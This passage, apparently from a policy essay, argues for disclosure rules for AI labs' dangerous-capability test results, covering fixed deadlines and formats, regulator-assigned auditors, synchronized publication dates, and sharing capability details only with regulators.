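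Delay is harder to justify once customers are using the model, because they may be in danger without knowing it. Delay also gives managers more time to profit from what they know. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers tended to trade on news of an undisclosed cyberattack where disclosure depended more on their own judgment, and were less likely to do so where state law clearly required them to report it. A rule for labs should therefore set a fixed deadline for publishing the result and require labs to send it to a regulator immediately.

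Labs could also comply by publishing vague results. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* models a manager who must disclose news but can choose how informative and complicated the report is, knowing that less sophisticated investors understand only simple reports. A fixed format would leave less room for this, for example by requiring every lab to state which tests it ran, how many attempts got past its safeguards, and what it changed afterward.

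If disclosure rules specify the tests in advance, labs can train models to do well on them. Outside auditors could vary the tests and check whether labs left out bad results. If the regulator assigned the auditors and paid them from a fee on all labs, they would have less reason to please the companies they examined.

Investors might still punish the most candid lab. A lab that publishes a frightening result can look riskier than a rival that has published nothing, even if the rival's model is more dangerous. If all labs published on the same dates, investors would see their results together and be less likely to read one lab's bad result as a problem at that company alone.

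Some investors may also buy shares in response to a disclosed danger. A report that a model can break into well-defended computer systems is evidence that the lab has built something powerful, and some investors may have bought shares for that reason after the news of Anthropic's encryption discovery. If dangerous capabilities attract investment, a lab has a reason to publicize the most alarming ones and understate how badly its safeguards work.

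A rule could reduce labs' temptation to promote a model by disclosing its dangerous capabilities. It would require labs to publish the failures of their safeguards and any resulting delay, but to give details of dangerous capabilities only to regulators and auditors. Investors would then learn what the danger might cost the lab without the disclosure also advertising the model. The public would have to trust the regulator's judgment about how dangerous the model was.
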